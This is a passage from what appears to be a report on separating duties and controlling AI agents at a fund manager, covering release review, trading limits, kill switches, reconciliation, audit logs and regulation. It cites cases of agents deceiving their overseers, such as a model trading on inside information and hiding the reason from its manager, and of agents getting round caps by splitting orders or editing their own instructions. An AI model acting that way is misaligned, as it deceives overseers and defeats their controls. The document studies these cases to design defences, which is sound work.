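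The coding agent may write the fix, but it should not decide that the situation is an emergency. Otherwise, an agent with a blocked release and a deadline could use the emergency route to finish its task. The firm should also count its emergency changes, because a team that makes ten a month is probably using the route to avoid ordinary review.

### Changes to the agents themselves

Amira's one-line instruction to treat Northfield's invoices as verified changed which payments the approving agent would accept. The firm should treat such an edit as a software release, with a request, a test, approval from someone else and installation through the pipeline. The same applies to a new tool, a new permission or a change of model.

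L3M does this for the instructions that its agents share. Agents may propose improvements, but only a person can publish them, because these instructions are the most privileged text an agent reads. An agent cannot increase its own permissions, but it can freely edit its own copy of the instructions. That may suit a research assistant, but a payments agent could gradually change how it treats a supplier without anyone approving the change. The fund manager should make its agents' instructions read-only and apply the same rule to any notes they keep between tasks.

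To test a change, the firm can give the old and new versions of the agent the same few hundred past requests, plus some planted bad ones, and have a person examine every decision that differs. This would expose Amira's line only if one of the requests was a doubtful invoice from Northfield, so the approver also has to read the edit, which here would take a few seconds.

Model updates are harder to control because the supplier may make them without asking the firm. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, the firm should do so and test any new version before moving to it. If it doesn't, the firm can give the agent the same requests every day and suspend its write access if its decisions change unexpectedly.

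### What the delay costs

A coding agent may finish a change in minutes and then wait hours for a person to review it. If the fund manager's agent produces 40 changes a day and each review takes half an hour, the firm needs 20 hours of review a day. Sorting the changes helps, as it does with payments. If only eight of them could affect money or the books, one person can review those in four hours, and automated tests and a reviewing agent can handle the other 32.

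Review by a second model is quicker, though less independent. In L3M's tests on 37 computer tasks, it added a median of 8.6 seconds to each reviewed command and increased the amount of text the models processed by about 50%. It made no clear difference to how many tasks the agent completed. When the reviewer objected and the agent defended its command, the reviewer withdrew its objection about nine times in ten. Many of those objections may have been mistaken, but a reviewer that withdraws them so often is a weak substitute for a colleague. The tests did not measure how many harmful commands the review stopped.

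Amazon's retail business accepted some delay in releasing code changes in March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 critical systems, requiring extra approvals and more documentation for each change. One of the outages reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders.

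AI's part in those outages is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor before somebody deleted the reference. Amazon says only one incident involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal page, and that AI-written code caused none of the incidents. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The reset is therefore better evidence of how damaging Amazon thought an outage could be than of the danger of AI-written code.

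For the fund manager, the harm from waiting depends on the change. If a correction to the fee formula waits a day for review, clients overpay by another £57, which the firm can refund. A fix for a security hole that thieves are already using should take the emergency route. Long queues can also make reviews worse, because programmers combine changes to avoid waiting twice, and a reviewer is more likely to miss a wrong divisor among 2,000 changed lines than among 20. The firm should therefore limit the size of each change as well as the number waiting.

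## Setting limits for orders that nobody approves one by one

A correction to the fee formula can wait a day for a reviewer, but a share order may be out of date within seconds. Suppose the fund manager has a trading agent that sends 60 buy and sell orders a minute for US shares. People took 33 seconds per decision with the best approval screen, so at that speed the firm would need about 33 reviewers working nonstop. Each order would also reach the market half a minute late, often at a price the agent would no longer choose.

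The firm therefore has to approve a range of orders in advance. Someone outside the trading desk sets a standing limit, and the gate passes orders within it to the broker and refuses the rest. A second person still approves the limit, but not each order within it. The separation of duties fails if the desk can change the limit or if the agent can send orders without going through the gate. Telling the agent to keep its orders under $1 million does not create a standing limit, because only the agent would enforce it.

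### How much a limit leaves exposed

Suppose the gate caps each order at $1 million, and the firm needs two minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. The most the agent could trade in that time is

exposure = largest order × orders per minute × minutes until stopped

which gives $1 million × 60 × 2 = $120 million. This is the earlier loss formula for the worst case, in which every order is wrong and as large as the gate allows. If the gate also caps the total at $10 million a minute, the exposure falls to $20 million. The loss would normally be much smaller than the exposure. If the shares fall 2% before the firm can sell them, it loses $2.4 million in the first case and $400,000 in the second.

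The cap has to apply to any 60-second period, not just each clock minute. Otherwise, a two-minute fault that starts halfway through one clock minute spans three of them, and the agent can trade $30 million.

A per-minute cap also does little if nobody notices the fault. The table shows the exposure after two minutes and after 45 minutes, about how long Knight Capital's faulty router kept sending orders. The last row adds a cap on the total position.

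| Limits in force | After 2 minutes | After 45 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| $1 million an order | $120 million | $2.7 billion |
| Also $10 million a minute | $20 million | $450 million |
| Also $15 million in total | $15 million | $15 million |

The total has to include orders still waiting in the market, because they could all trade at once. The firm also needs the cap per minute, because an agent that keeps buying and selling the same shares never builds up a large position but loses a little on each round trip.

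### The US rule on market access

American brokers have had to enforce such limits since the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, including those that provide this access to customers. A broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, either individually or over a short period.

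The rule puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which are staff views and not rules, state that only the broker may adjust a customer's limit during the day. They also allow the broker to use control software from an exchange or another supplier, provided that the broker controls the settings and the supplier is independent of the customer. Under this rule, a customer's agent should have no way to change a limit.

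The limit still applies when a person approves the order. According to the SEC staff, the controls cover every order, whether a trader enters it or a computer generates it. If an electronic system has any part in executing the trade, the broker must run automated checks first.

The rule lets the broker choose the thresholds, but the broker should be able to justify each one and show how it limits the broker's exposure. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

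The fund manager can't rely on its broker's limit alone, because the rule's financial checks are meant to limit the broker's losses. A broker might reasonably let the manager trade $500 million a day because it trusts the manager to pay, but a mistake of that size could ruin one of the manager's funds. The manager therefore needs lower limits of its own, and it should test them, because Knight's router failed in 2012 even though the rule was already in force.

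### RTS 6 and ESMA's briefing

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, explicitly requires segregation of duties at investment firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must separate its trading desks from risk control, compliance and other supporting functions so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading, as Leeson did at Barings.

RTS 6 also separates the roles in releasing an algorithm. The firm must test the algorithm away from its live systems, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its deployment and every substantial update. The firm must record who made each material change and who approved it. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments and trading venues, on the price, value and number of orders, and on positions. The risk function validates these arrangements every year,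 and internal audit checks the validation report. The firm must also test its systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

The regulation's chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* lists the checks on orders before they reach the market. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and other limits cap each order's value and volume and the number of messages a firm can send.

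In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator published a briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). It covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, and touches on AI. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* traces the briefing to a review of firms' pre-trade controls that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic share markets. A mistaken basket order from Citigroup had set off the crash.

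Under the briefing, a firm cannot easily avoid these rules by having a person approve the agent's orders. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading with human intervention still counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets even one order parameter for a purpose other than routing or post-trade processing. An order would therefore count even if the agent chose only its price. The briefing is not binding, and CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that firms do not have to explain departures from it. ESMA still encourages firms to check their compliance against it, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

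### Why a size limit is not a loss limit

When a firm buys shares, a cap on the order's value also caps the loss, because the firm can't lose more than it paid. With options, the loss can exceed the order's value. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, called the strike, and obliges the option's seller to buy them at that price if asked. One contract usually covers 100 shares.

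Wang and Saxena give the example of a trader who sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95, collecting a net $1 a share. If the shares become worthless, the trader has to buy them at $100 but can sell them at $95. The loss is $5 a share less the $1 collected, or $400 on a contract for 100 shares. Without the second put, the loss is $100 a share less the $1, or $9,900 a contract, ignoring the small saving from not buying that put. If the trader sells call options, which give the right to buy shares, without protection, the loss has no upper limit because a share price can keep rising.

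The gate has to calculate the most an order could lose and compare that with a loss limit. A limit on the number of contracts would not stop the more dangerous order, which has one contract where the protected version has two. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the maximum loss for the whole order and for each part alone, because the sale could go through before the protective purchase does.

Of the 26 systems in their October 2026 study, 17 can trade with no mandatory human step, and 13 can reach an unbounded loss. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit outside the model before an order goes out, but only four calculate and enforce a maximum loss. Four of the 13 systems that can reach an unbounded loss have a cap on order size.

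Human approval does not rule out an unbounded loss either. Two brokers in the study, Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, require the customer to approve every order, but the customer can still approve one that has no protection. The approval screen should therefore show the maximum loss, calculated by the broker.

Limits also have to cover the type of order an agent places. Webull's software for agents includes controls on order value and quantity, but Wang and Saxena found that neither of its two programs for checking option orders uses them. Robinhood and Alpaca avoid unbounded losses more simply, by not offering agents unprotected option sales. Wang and Saxena suggest that brokers approve each agent for particular kinds of options trade, separately from approving its owner. US brokers already assess a customer's experience and finances before allowing riskier trades, but this assessment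 doesn't cover the customer's software.

The study covers mostly retail tools and no bank's own trading desk. Its scores come from published documents and code, so a live system may have more or fewer safeguards. The counts therefore don't measure how well banks control their agents, though the arithmetic of the $9,900 loss would be the same at a bank. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

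### What order checks prevent and cost

Limits also block some legitimate trading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated share market by comparing sessions with and without a gate. Two Claude models received ordinary tasks, such as offering to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices to earn the difference. A separate detector looked for suspicious patterns in the trades.

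All the detector's alerts were for self-matches, in which an agent's order trades against another of its own. This can mislead other traders about how much demand there is. With only the task instructions and no gate, Sonnet 5.5 self-matched in 10 of 30 sessions, and the gate reduced this to zero. The gate also cut the trading Sonnet completed on both sides of the market by about 15%. Most of that reduction came from the rule against placing orders at too many different prices, which accounted for 63 of the gate's 89 rejections. Only nine were for exceeding the cap on total size. A firm that records the reason for each rejection can find out which limit is blocking its trades.

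Sonnet was still submitting orders that would have made it trade with itself, but the detector raised no alerts because the gate rejected those orders before they could become trades. The firm should count rejected orders as well as alerts, since a sudden rise in rejections may be the first sign of a fault in the agent.

In sessions without a gate, a one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced the number in which Sonnet traded with itself from 10 of 30 to two. The smaller model, Haiku 5.5, rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its completed trades by about a fifth with no detectable benefit.

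The study also compared limits on single orders with limits on the total. A gate that rejects an order for 60 lots (a lot is a standard quantity of shares) may accept six orders of 10 lots, much as the payments agent split $96,000 into ten parts. A cap on the total prevents this but is hard to set well. A cap at twice the quantity usually available at the best price barely affected two simple programs that buy shares gradually. With the cap at half that level, one of them bought 20 percentage points less of its target, and the cap shut out large market makers almost entirely.

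Nandi and colleagues designed programs to search for abusive strategies, and even the stricter cap only partly reduced those programs' gains. The best gain the programs found fell by roughly 40% under the looser cap and by 59% to 67% under the stricter one, though these are rough comparisons between different searches. The firm would still need people or software to look for market abuse after the event. These results come from a simple simulated market, so the fund manager would have to measure the costs on its own orders.

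### An agent on a live practice account

Simulations also leave out many practical faults. Only 47 of the 80 trading-agent studies examined in *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reported explicit trading costs. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) instead describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a practice account with live market prices but no real money.

AllPath gives each trading strategy a level of authorisation. At "notify", the system only alerts its operator when a rule is triggered. At "confirm", it prepares an order and waits for approval, and at "auto", it trades within fixed caps. The operator can mark a rule as "hard", which leaves the agent no discretion over it. Fixed code checks every order against caps on its value and on the number of trades a day. The agent can't change the caps or its own level of authorisation.

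The agent can, however, propose changes to its trading rules after reviewing each day. For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve these changes. He accepted four and rejected two, taking a median of 8.8 hours to decide. For the next five weeks, changes that passed the code's checks took effect automatically, usually within about two minutes. The system applied 56 changes, and the checks rejected none. The operator removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days.

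Removing a rule does not prove that it was bad, and the market changed between the two periods. But the code could not judge whether a change was sensible. The two changes the operator rejected had also passed every check, and he rejected them because he disagreed with the agent about where the market was heading. The fund manager should therefore not treat a new strategy as approved just because it stays within the caps.

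One of AllPath's position limits had never worked. The agent's rules let it keep buying a stock while the stock's weight in the portfolio was below 12, which was intended to mean 12%. The system recorded weights as decimals, so the limit was actually 1,200%. The agent found the mistake during a nightly review, and the operator approved the correction. A firm can catch such errors by testing each limit with an order that should be rejected.

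Another fault went unnoticed for days. The operator believed four strategies were live, but they were still marked as drafts, so the system was not monitoring them or applying their stop-losses (instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level). Every screen showed them as normal. Zhang then added a permanent "not monitored" label.

The system's operator wrote the study, which covers only that system, so it provides no reliable failure rates. It does show that limits can fail silently, and that a firm has to check both that each limit is in force and that it is set at the right level.

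### Who may raise a limit

At the fund manager, the head of risk still has to approve any higher limit, and whoever maintains the agent's instructions should not take part in the approval. Otherwise, the same person could change both what the agent tries to do and how much it may trade.

The request should state the reason, the new amount and an end time. If one of the funds has to make unusually large trades on Friday, the head of risk might raise the cap from $10 million to $20 million a minute until the market closes. The gate should then restore the old cap automatically, because people easily forget to. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, mentions both documenting the reasons for adjustments and making sure temporary ones revert. It also describes firms with unreasonable thresholds for their trading desks, and firms that let a trading venue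 set thresholds for them.

But any trader or risk officer should be able to lower a limit alone, because a delay can be costly and a mistake usually causes only some missed trades. A program could also lower it automatically when prices become unusually volatile. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds a safeguard for orders already waiting when a limit is lowered. Each order carries the version number of the authority that allowed it, say 41. If market conditions trigger a cut in the agent's limit, the version becomes 42, and the last check before orders reach the broker rejects any still marked 41. The agent then has to request the order again under the new limit.

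Shajari tested this only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. His design also lets an agent's authority recover when conditions improve, up to a ceiling set by the person or firm it acts for. The fund manager might prefer to have a person restore the limit, as AllPath does. If AllPath's account falls too far from its peak, changes to its trading rules need approval again until a person resets the system, though this safeguard has never been triggered in use.

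### Adding up several agents' orders

If the fund manager runs five trading agents and gives each a cap of $10 million a minute, together they can trade $100 million in two minutes. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news are likely to make similar mistakes, so they may well all reach their caps at the same time. The firm therefore needs a shared cap as well as one for each agent.

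To enforce a cap that several agents share, the gate has to check the total and reserve room for the new order in a single step. Suppose the agents have used $9 million of a $10 million cap, and two of them each request a $1 million order at the same time. If the gate checks both orders before adding either to the total, it will approve both and bring the total to $11 million.

This total should add the agents' purchases and sales together rather than net them. If one agent buys $5 million of shares and another sells $5 million of different shares, the firm has traded $10 million and could lose money on both. If they trade the same shares, their orders may match each other, so the check for self-matches has to cover all of the firm's agents.

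A fund manager that uses several brokers has to do this adding up itself, because each broker sees only the orders it receives. An agent could stay within three brokers' limits and still trade three times as much as any of them would allow. SEC staff identified a similar problem inside brokers and advised that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them.

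Each order also needs a label identifying the agent that sent it, so that staff can stop one faulty agent without stopping the other four. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order.

### What a kill switch leaves open

RTS 6 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. Cancelling orders does not reverse trades that have already happened. It also does not stop an agent from sending new orders, so the firm should block new orders before cancelling the existing ones. Some of the existing orders may still trade before the cancellation reaches the market.

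Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave the firm with more risk than letting it finish. Suppose the agent buys $12 million of shares and is about to sell $12 million of index futures to hedge against a fall in the market. If somebody uses the kill switch between the two trades, the shares are left unhedged, and a 3% fall in the market would cost the firm about $360,000. Cancelling every order can also remove stop-losses that protect older positions.

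Even without a kill switch, a system can leave a position half closed. During an outage, AllPath sold the shares in a combined position but could not close the related options for two and a half hours, despite 18 recorded attempts.

A person therefore has to take over the positions when the agent stops. The business continuity section of *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires firms to have other arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. At the fund manager, a trader on duty would need a current list of positions from the broker and a login that the agent can't use. Selling everything at once might push the price down, so the trader may do better to sell the missing futures first and reduce the shares gradually.

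The trader's orders could run into the limits that were meant to contain the agent. AllPath handles this by exempting orders that close an options position from its limits on order value. The fund manager could do something similar, but the gate has to confirm from the broker's records that the order reduces a position, and count orders already waiting. Two orders to sell the same $12 million of shares would each look like a reduction, but together they would leave the firm owing $12 million of shares that it does not own.

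Anyone on duty should be able to use the kill switch alone, as with pausing the payment program. Restarting should take two people, one of them from outside the desk. RTS 6 requires firms to test their continuity arrangements every year. A useful test for the fund manager would be to stop the agent between the share purchase and the futures sale, and see whether the trader on duty can spot the missing sale and has the access to complete it.

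## Reconciling the books and showing auditors that the separation holds

A trader who takes over from a stopped agent works from the broker's list of positions, because the agent's own record of what it has bought may be wrong. The firm also needs to compare its books with outside records all the time, because nobody approves the individual orders and small payments that go out under standing limits, and the first real check on them comes afterward.

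Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 mistaken payments of a kind that reconciliation can detect, and reconciliation misses one in ten. If a person and a reviewing agent check the payments first and together miss 7.6%, as in the earlier example, 76 mistakes go out and about eight remain undiscovered. If standing limits replace those checks, all 1,000 go out and 100 remain undiscovered. Halving reconciliation's miss rate would uncover about four more mistakes in the first case and 50 in the second.

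### Records the agent cannot edit

The agent that posts entries must not reconcile them or be able to edit the records they are checked against. If the operations agent posts trades to the ledger and also keeps the list of trades it made, the ledger and the list will agree even when both are wrong. The fund manager can check the ledger against at least four kinds of outside record.

| What the firm checks | Outside record | What the comparison can expose | What would still match |
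|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | Broker's confirmations | An order that the broker filled only in part | A trade outside the fund's mandate |
| Holdings | Custodian's statement | Shares that never arrived | Shares bought at a poor price |
| Cash | Bank statement | A payment sent twice but entered once | A payment to a thief's account |
| Debts to suppliers | Supplier's statement | A payment to a thief's account | An inflated invoice from Amira's brother |

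A £48,000 payment to a thief appears as £48,000 in both the ledger and the bank statement, so the two reconcile. The theft comes to light in the real supplier's next statement, which still lists the invoice as unpaid. No statement would reveal the inflated invoice, because the supplier is part of the fraud. Reconciliation therefore can't replace approval of new suppliers and changes to bank details.

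Like the reviewing agent, the comparison program should fetch each record itself, using a read-only login, and ignore any copy the operations agent has saved.

An agent's memory needs checking too. Ren and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent orders 1,000 shares and the broker fills only 800. The agent's memory then shows a holding of 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800. If the agent sold 3,000, it would be selling 200 shares it doesn't have. They also describe an experiment called TradeTrap, in which tampering with a trading agent's stored information led to a 61% loss that its risk controls failed to prevent. The fund manager's agents should look up their positions with the broker before each order instead of relying on memory.

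How often reconciliation would catch such errors is unknown. Ren and colleagues found no study in which researchers planted faults in an agent's books and then reconciled those books with a broker's records, so the one-in-ten miss rate above is only an assumption.

### How often to compare

Daily reconciliation suited clerks who entered 40 payments a day. For an agent, the firm can estimate the worst case:

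actions at risk = actions per hour × (hours between comparisons + hours to respond)

In the earlier example, 450 of the agent's 600 requests an hour went out under standing limits. If the agent works around the clock, the firm compares records once a day, and staff take four hours to respond to a difference, a fault could affect 12,600 payments before anyone stops it (450 × 28 hours). Comparing every hour reduces that to 2,250. Comparing every half hour only reduces it to 2,025, because most of the remaining delay is the response time. The firm would gain more by keeping the hourly comparison and having the gate pause the agent automatically when unexplained differences pass a set total, which would cut the number to about 450.

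Outside records may not arrive often. A bank can usually report payments during the day, but a custodian may send only one statement a day. The firm then needs a cap on how much the agent can trade or pay between statements.

Frequent comparisons also produce false alarms. A payment sent at 10:59 may not yet appear in the bank's records at 11:00. The matching program can wait as long as each kind of transaction normally takes to appear before reporting a difference. The operations agent must not set these waiting times, since longer ones would hide its errors for longer.

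### One difference, from discovery to write-off

In an earlier example, the fund's ledger showed 10,000 shares and the custodian's statement showed 9,000. One agent wrote off the missing 1,000, worth £20,000, and nobody chased the broker, Calder. The table shows how the firm could have handled the same difference. In the table, the company that issued the shares pays a dividend of 50p a share before Calder delivers the missing 1,000, so the fund is owed £500.

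| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the records | Matching program | It reports 1,000 missing shares |
| Look for the cause | Investigating agent, read-only | It finds that Calder confirmed 10,000 shares but delivered 9,000 |
| Confirm the cause | Dan, a reconciliation clerk | Calder admits the failure and delivers the rest two days later |
| Claim the dividend | Dan | Calder pays £425 and disputes £75 |
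| Propose a write-off | Dan | He requests a £75 write-off, linked to the original difference |
| Approve it | Financial controller | She checks Calder's and the custodian's records |
| Post the entry | Deployer | It checks the approval token and posts £75 |
| Close the difference | Matching program | It closes the item once the records agree |

The operations agent, which posted the original trade, takes no part in the reconciliation. The matching program follows fixed rules, because comparing two quantities doesn't need a language model. A language model is more useful for finding the cause of a mismatch, which may be in an email or a broker's notice. Dan still confirms the cause with Calder, in case the agent has relied on a forged message. He can propose a write-off but not post one, and the controller can approve only what somebody else has proposed.

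An agent could also hide a discrepancy between records without writing it off. It might move the discrepancy to a suspense account, which holds items that nobody has explained yet, or loosen the rule for matching records. The controller should therefore see the age and total of all suspense items, and the firm should treat a change to the matching rules as a software release.

Many firms let their systems close very small differences automatically. With a tolerance of £5, if a firm made 450 payments an hour around the clock and each were wrong by £4, it would lose £43,200 a day and its systems would report none of the differences. Firms therefore need a cap on the total written off each day as well as on each item.

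### Reconstructing one decision

Reconciliation can show that a payment was wrong, but not why the agent proposed it or who let it through. Ren and colleagues suggest testing whether a firm has kept enough evidence by checking that a reviewer can reconstruct any single decision from the records alone, without asking the agent.

They rank evidence by how independent it is of the agent, roughly as an auditor would. The examples in the table apply this ranking to the £48,000 payment to Northfield.

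| Kind of evidence, weakest first | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's own explanation | "The invoice matches and the supplier is verified" |
| Internal records | The gate's log of the request, approval and token |
| Repeating the decision | Giving the same invoice to the same version of the agent |
| Inspecting the model | Examining the model's internal activity |
| Outside confirmation | The bank's record of the payee and amount |

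The agent's explanation ranks lowest because it can be false. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, researchers had GPT-4, now an old model, manage trading and gave it inside information. It traded on that information in most runs and usually concealed the reason in its reports to its manager. An auditor who relied on such a report would have accepted a false account of an illegal trade.

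The ranking is a good guide to which evidence to trust, but the strongest evidence does not answer every question. The bank's record proves that £48,000 left the firm, but only the internal log can establish that Ben approved it. Suppliers of commercial models usually don't give customers the access needed to inspect the model. The fund manager will therefore depend mainly on its own log and check it against outside records where the two overlap.

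To reconstruct a decision, a reviewer needs five things:

- the information the agent used, with its source and time of arrival
- the agent's stated reasoning
- a link from the action to the request and authority behind it
- the version of the model and its instructions
- any approval, refusal or change by a person

Ren and colleagues found no study that records all five, and the closest record three. Gong and colleagues' design, for example, records the link to the request, the human approvals and the policy version, but not the information that led the agent to make the request. The finding is provisional because one person classified the studies, often from summaries. It also covers only research projects, not banks' own systems, which may record more.

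The fund manager already gets much of this from the gate. It would have to add a copy of each document the agent read and the version of the model and instructions in use. It should also record changes to the agent's memory. Suppose the agent reads a forged letter on Monday, saves a note that Calder's new account is genuine, and relies on that note on Wednesday and Friday. A log of Friday's request alone would not lead back to the letter. If the log also lists the notes the agent used for each request, a reviewer can find the letter and then every other request that depended on it.

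Recording these links at the time is much easier than working them out later. On a test of failed tasks by teams of agents, the best method Ren and colleagues cite identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%. Firms also shouldn't wait for a loss before looking for corrupted decisions. In another study Ren and colleagues cite, the median loss from a successful attack on a trading agent was zero, so most of the corrupted decisions would not have stood out in the accounts.

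### Keeping the log complete

A log can lose records even when nobody tampers with it. If several programs write to the end of the same file at once, one can overwrite another's record, or two records can run together into a line that no program can read. Jing measured this for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
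|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

A lock that makes each program wait its turn to write fixed the loss of records. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long, which would rarely matter for a payment. The figures come from one computer, and a back office where programs seldom write at the same moment would lose fewer records. Even without the lock, the system had recorded every step when requests arrived one at a time, so a firm that tests its log with one agent and then runs five could easily miss the problem.

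Jing also found that the software reading the log skipped unreadable lines without any warning, so a firm should count them separately.

To detect deliberate changes to the log, many systems use a hash chain, in which each record contains a hash of the one before, so altering or deleting a record breaks the chain. Somebody who can rewrite the whole log can calculate a new chain, so the auditor should keep a daily copy of the latest hash where the firm's administrators can't edit it. A hash chain also doesn't reveal a record that never reached the file. The gate can number each request on arrival so that a missing record leaves a gap in the sequence.

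If the gate cannot write to the log, it should refuse the action. Jing tested this and other faults, and the system failed closed in 87.5% of cases. It did not in the other 12.5%, so a firm has good reason to run such tests itself.

### Tests an auditor can run

Auditors have little research on agents to draw on. Ren and colleagues found only two studies that address audit, incident review or examination by a supervisor. Four tests follow fairly directly from the design in the earlier sections.

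**Auditors should attempt what the rules forbid.** On a copy of the payment system, the auditor uses the operations agent's login to enter a payment and then approve it. Chloe tries to approve a request that the agent made on her behalf. Each time, the auditor checks whether money would have moved, since an error message does not prove that the payment stopped. The auditor should also include some legitimate requests, because a broken system that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

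Such tests can go wrong in two ways. One of Jing's deliberate faults stopped having any effect after a software change. This lowered the measured fail-closed rate from 87.5% to 81.2%, although the system had not become less safe. The auditor therefore has to confirm that each fault occurred. In another test, two commands reached the live system through an administrator's network connection and deleted a protected file. Jing noticed and restored it, but a payment could be much harder to reverse. The test copy should therefore have no connection to the firm's bank and no working passwords for live systems.

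**To find actions that bypassed the log**, the auditor has to start from a record outside it, as with the sampling of software changes. The auditor matches each payment on the bank's list to a used approval token. If the firm puts the token's number in the payment reference, a program can match every payment instead of a sample.

Suppose the bank lists 300,000 payments for the month and 299,998 match. A random sample of 25 would almost certainly miss both exceptions. One may be a payment staff sent under the manual procedure while the gate was down. If nobody can explain the other, somebody has found a route around the gate. The auditor can run the same check on ledger entries by starting from the database's own record of changes.

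The auditor first reruns the gate's past decisions, and each result should match the original. If one doesn't, the policy, the software or the record has changed without explanation.

An agent may not repeat its decision when auditors replay the same inputs. In a study that Ren and colleagues cite, with more than 4,700 runs on three financial tasks, the most advanced models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. A single replay that differs is therefore weak evidence of tampering. If an agent normally makes the same choice half the time, the chance that ten independent replays all differ from the original is about one in 1,000 (0.5^10), so that result would justify an investigation. Consistent answers don't prove that the agent is right. Some smaller models in the study were almost perfectly consistent but only 20% to 42% accurate.

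Replays are also useful for finding causes. The auditor can run Friday's request for Calder several times with the forged letter and several times without it to see whether the letter changed the result.

The auditor recounts how many parties must act together to cause each costly outcome, using current permissions and treating agents with the same administrator as one party. Permissions change during the year, so a count on the day of the audit can miss periods when one party could act alone. For example, if Farah received release access for two hours during an emergency in March, one person could have changed the pricing software in that time. The auditor should use the history of permission changes to find every such period, then examine each release made during it.

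An AI agent could help with the volume of this work. Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that has read-only access to the records and runs on a different model family from the agents it examines. Ordinary software would do the matching and replays. The audit agent would draft findings, citing the record behind each one, and a person would check those records before signing. Ren and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and models from different families still share many errors. The citations are probably the most valuable part, because they let the person check a finding without relying on the agent's summary.

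### Binding rules on records and supervision

Most of the binding rules that apply to a firm's agents were not written with agents in mind. FINRA (2025) reminds US brokers in its annual oversight report for 2026 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. FINRA's Rule 3110, for example, requires a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. Ren and colleagues explain that the SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with a trail from which they can recreate any record that somebody changes or deletes. It is unclear whether an agent's instructions, memory and reasoning count as records under this rule.

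The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and firms to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act does not list algorithmic trading as high-risk, so these requirements may not apply to a trading agent. The clearest binding rule on segregation of duties is still the one in RTS 6, which requires firms to separate trading desks from control functions.

### Supervisors' advice on agents

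FINRA says its report creates no new requirements. It warns that agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority their user intended, and that tasks with many steps can be hard to audit. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person and how to monitor an agent's access, track its actions and decisions, and restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used and when. Elsewhere, it recommends least privilege and regular access reviews for both human and non-human accounts.

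The chapter on generative AI does not mention segregation of duties. A broker could follow all its suggestions about agents and still let one agent both enter and approve a payment, as long as the broker tracked both actions. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes the kinds of agent that brokers are beginning to explore, including some that execute trades. It also creates no new requirements and does not discuss dividing duties between agents.

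In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority applies its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the guidance's three main subjects: the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Segregation of duties is not among them, although a supervisor could reasonably raise it under governance.

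The lawyers expect closer scrutiny and advise firms to be ready with evidence of how they meet the regulator's expectations. Similarly, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement over failings the regulator found at more than 200 firms.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, even if another company supplied the agent. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payment instructions from a customer's agent. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*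 (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

These expectations give managers a strong reason to separate duties, because managers will have to answer for an agent's mistakes. But a manager could understand well how autonomous an agent is and still let it approve its own requests.

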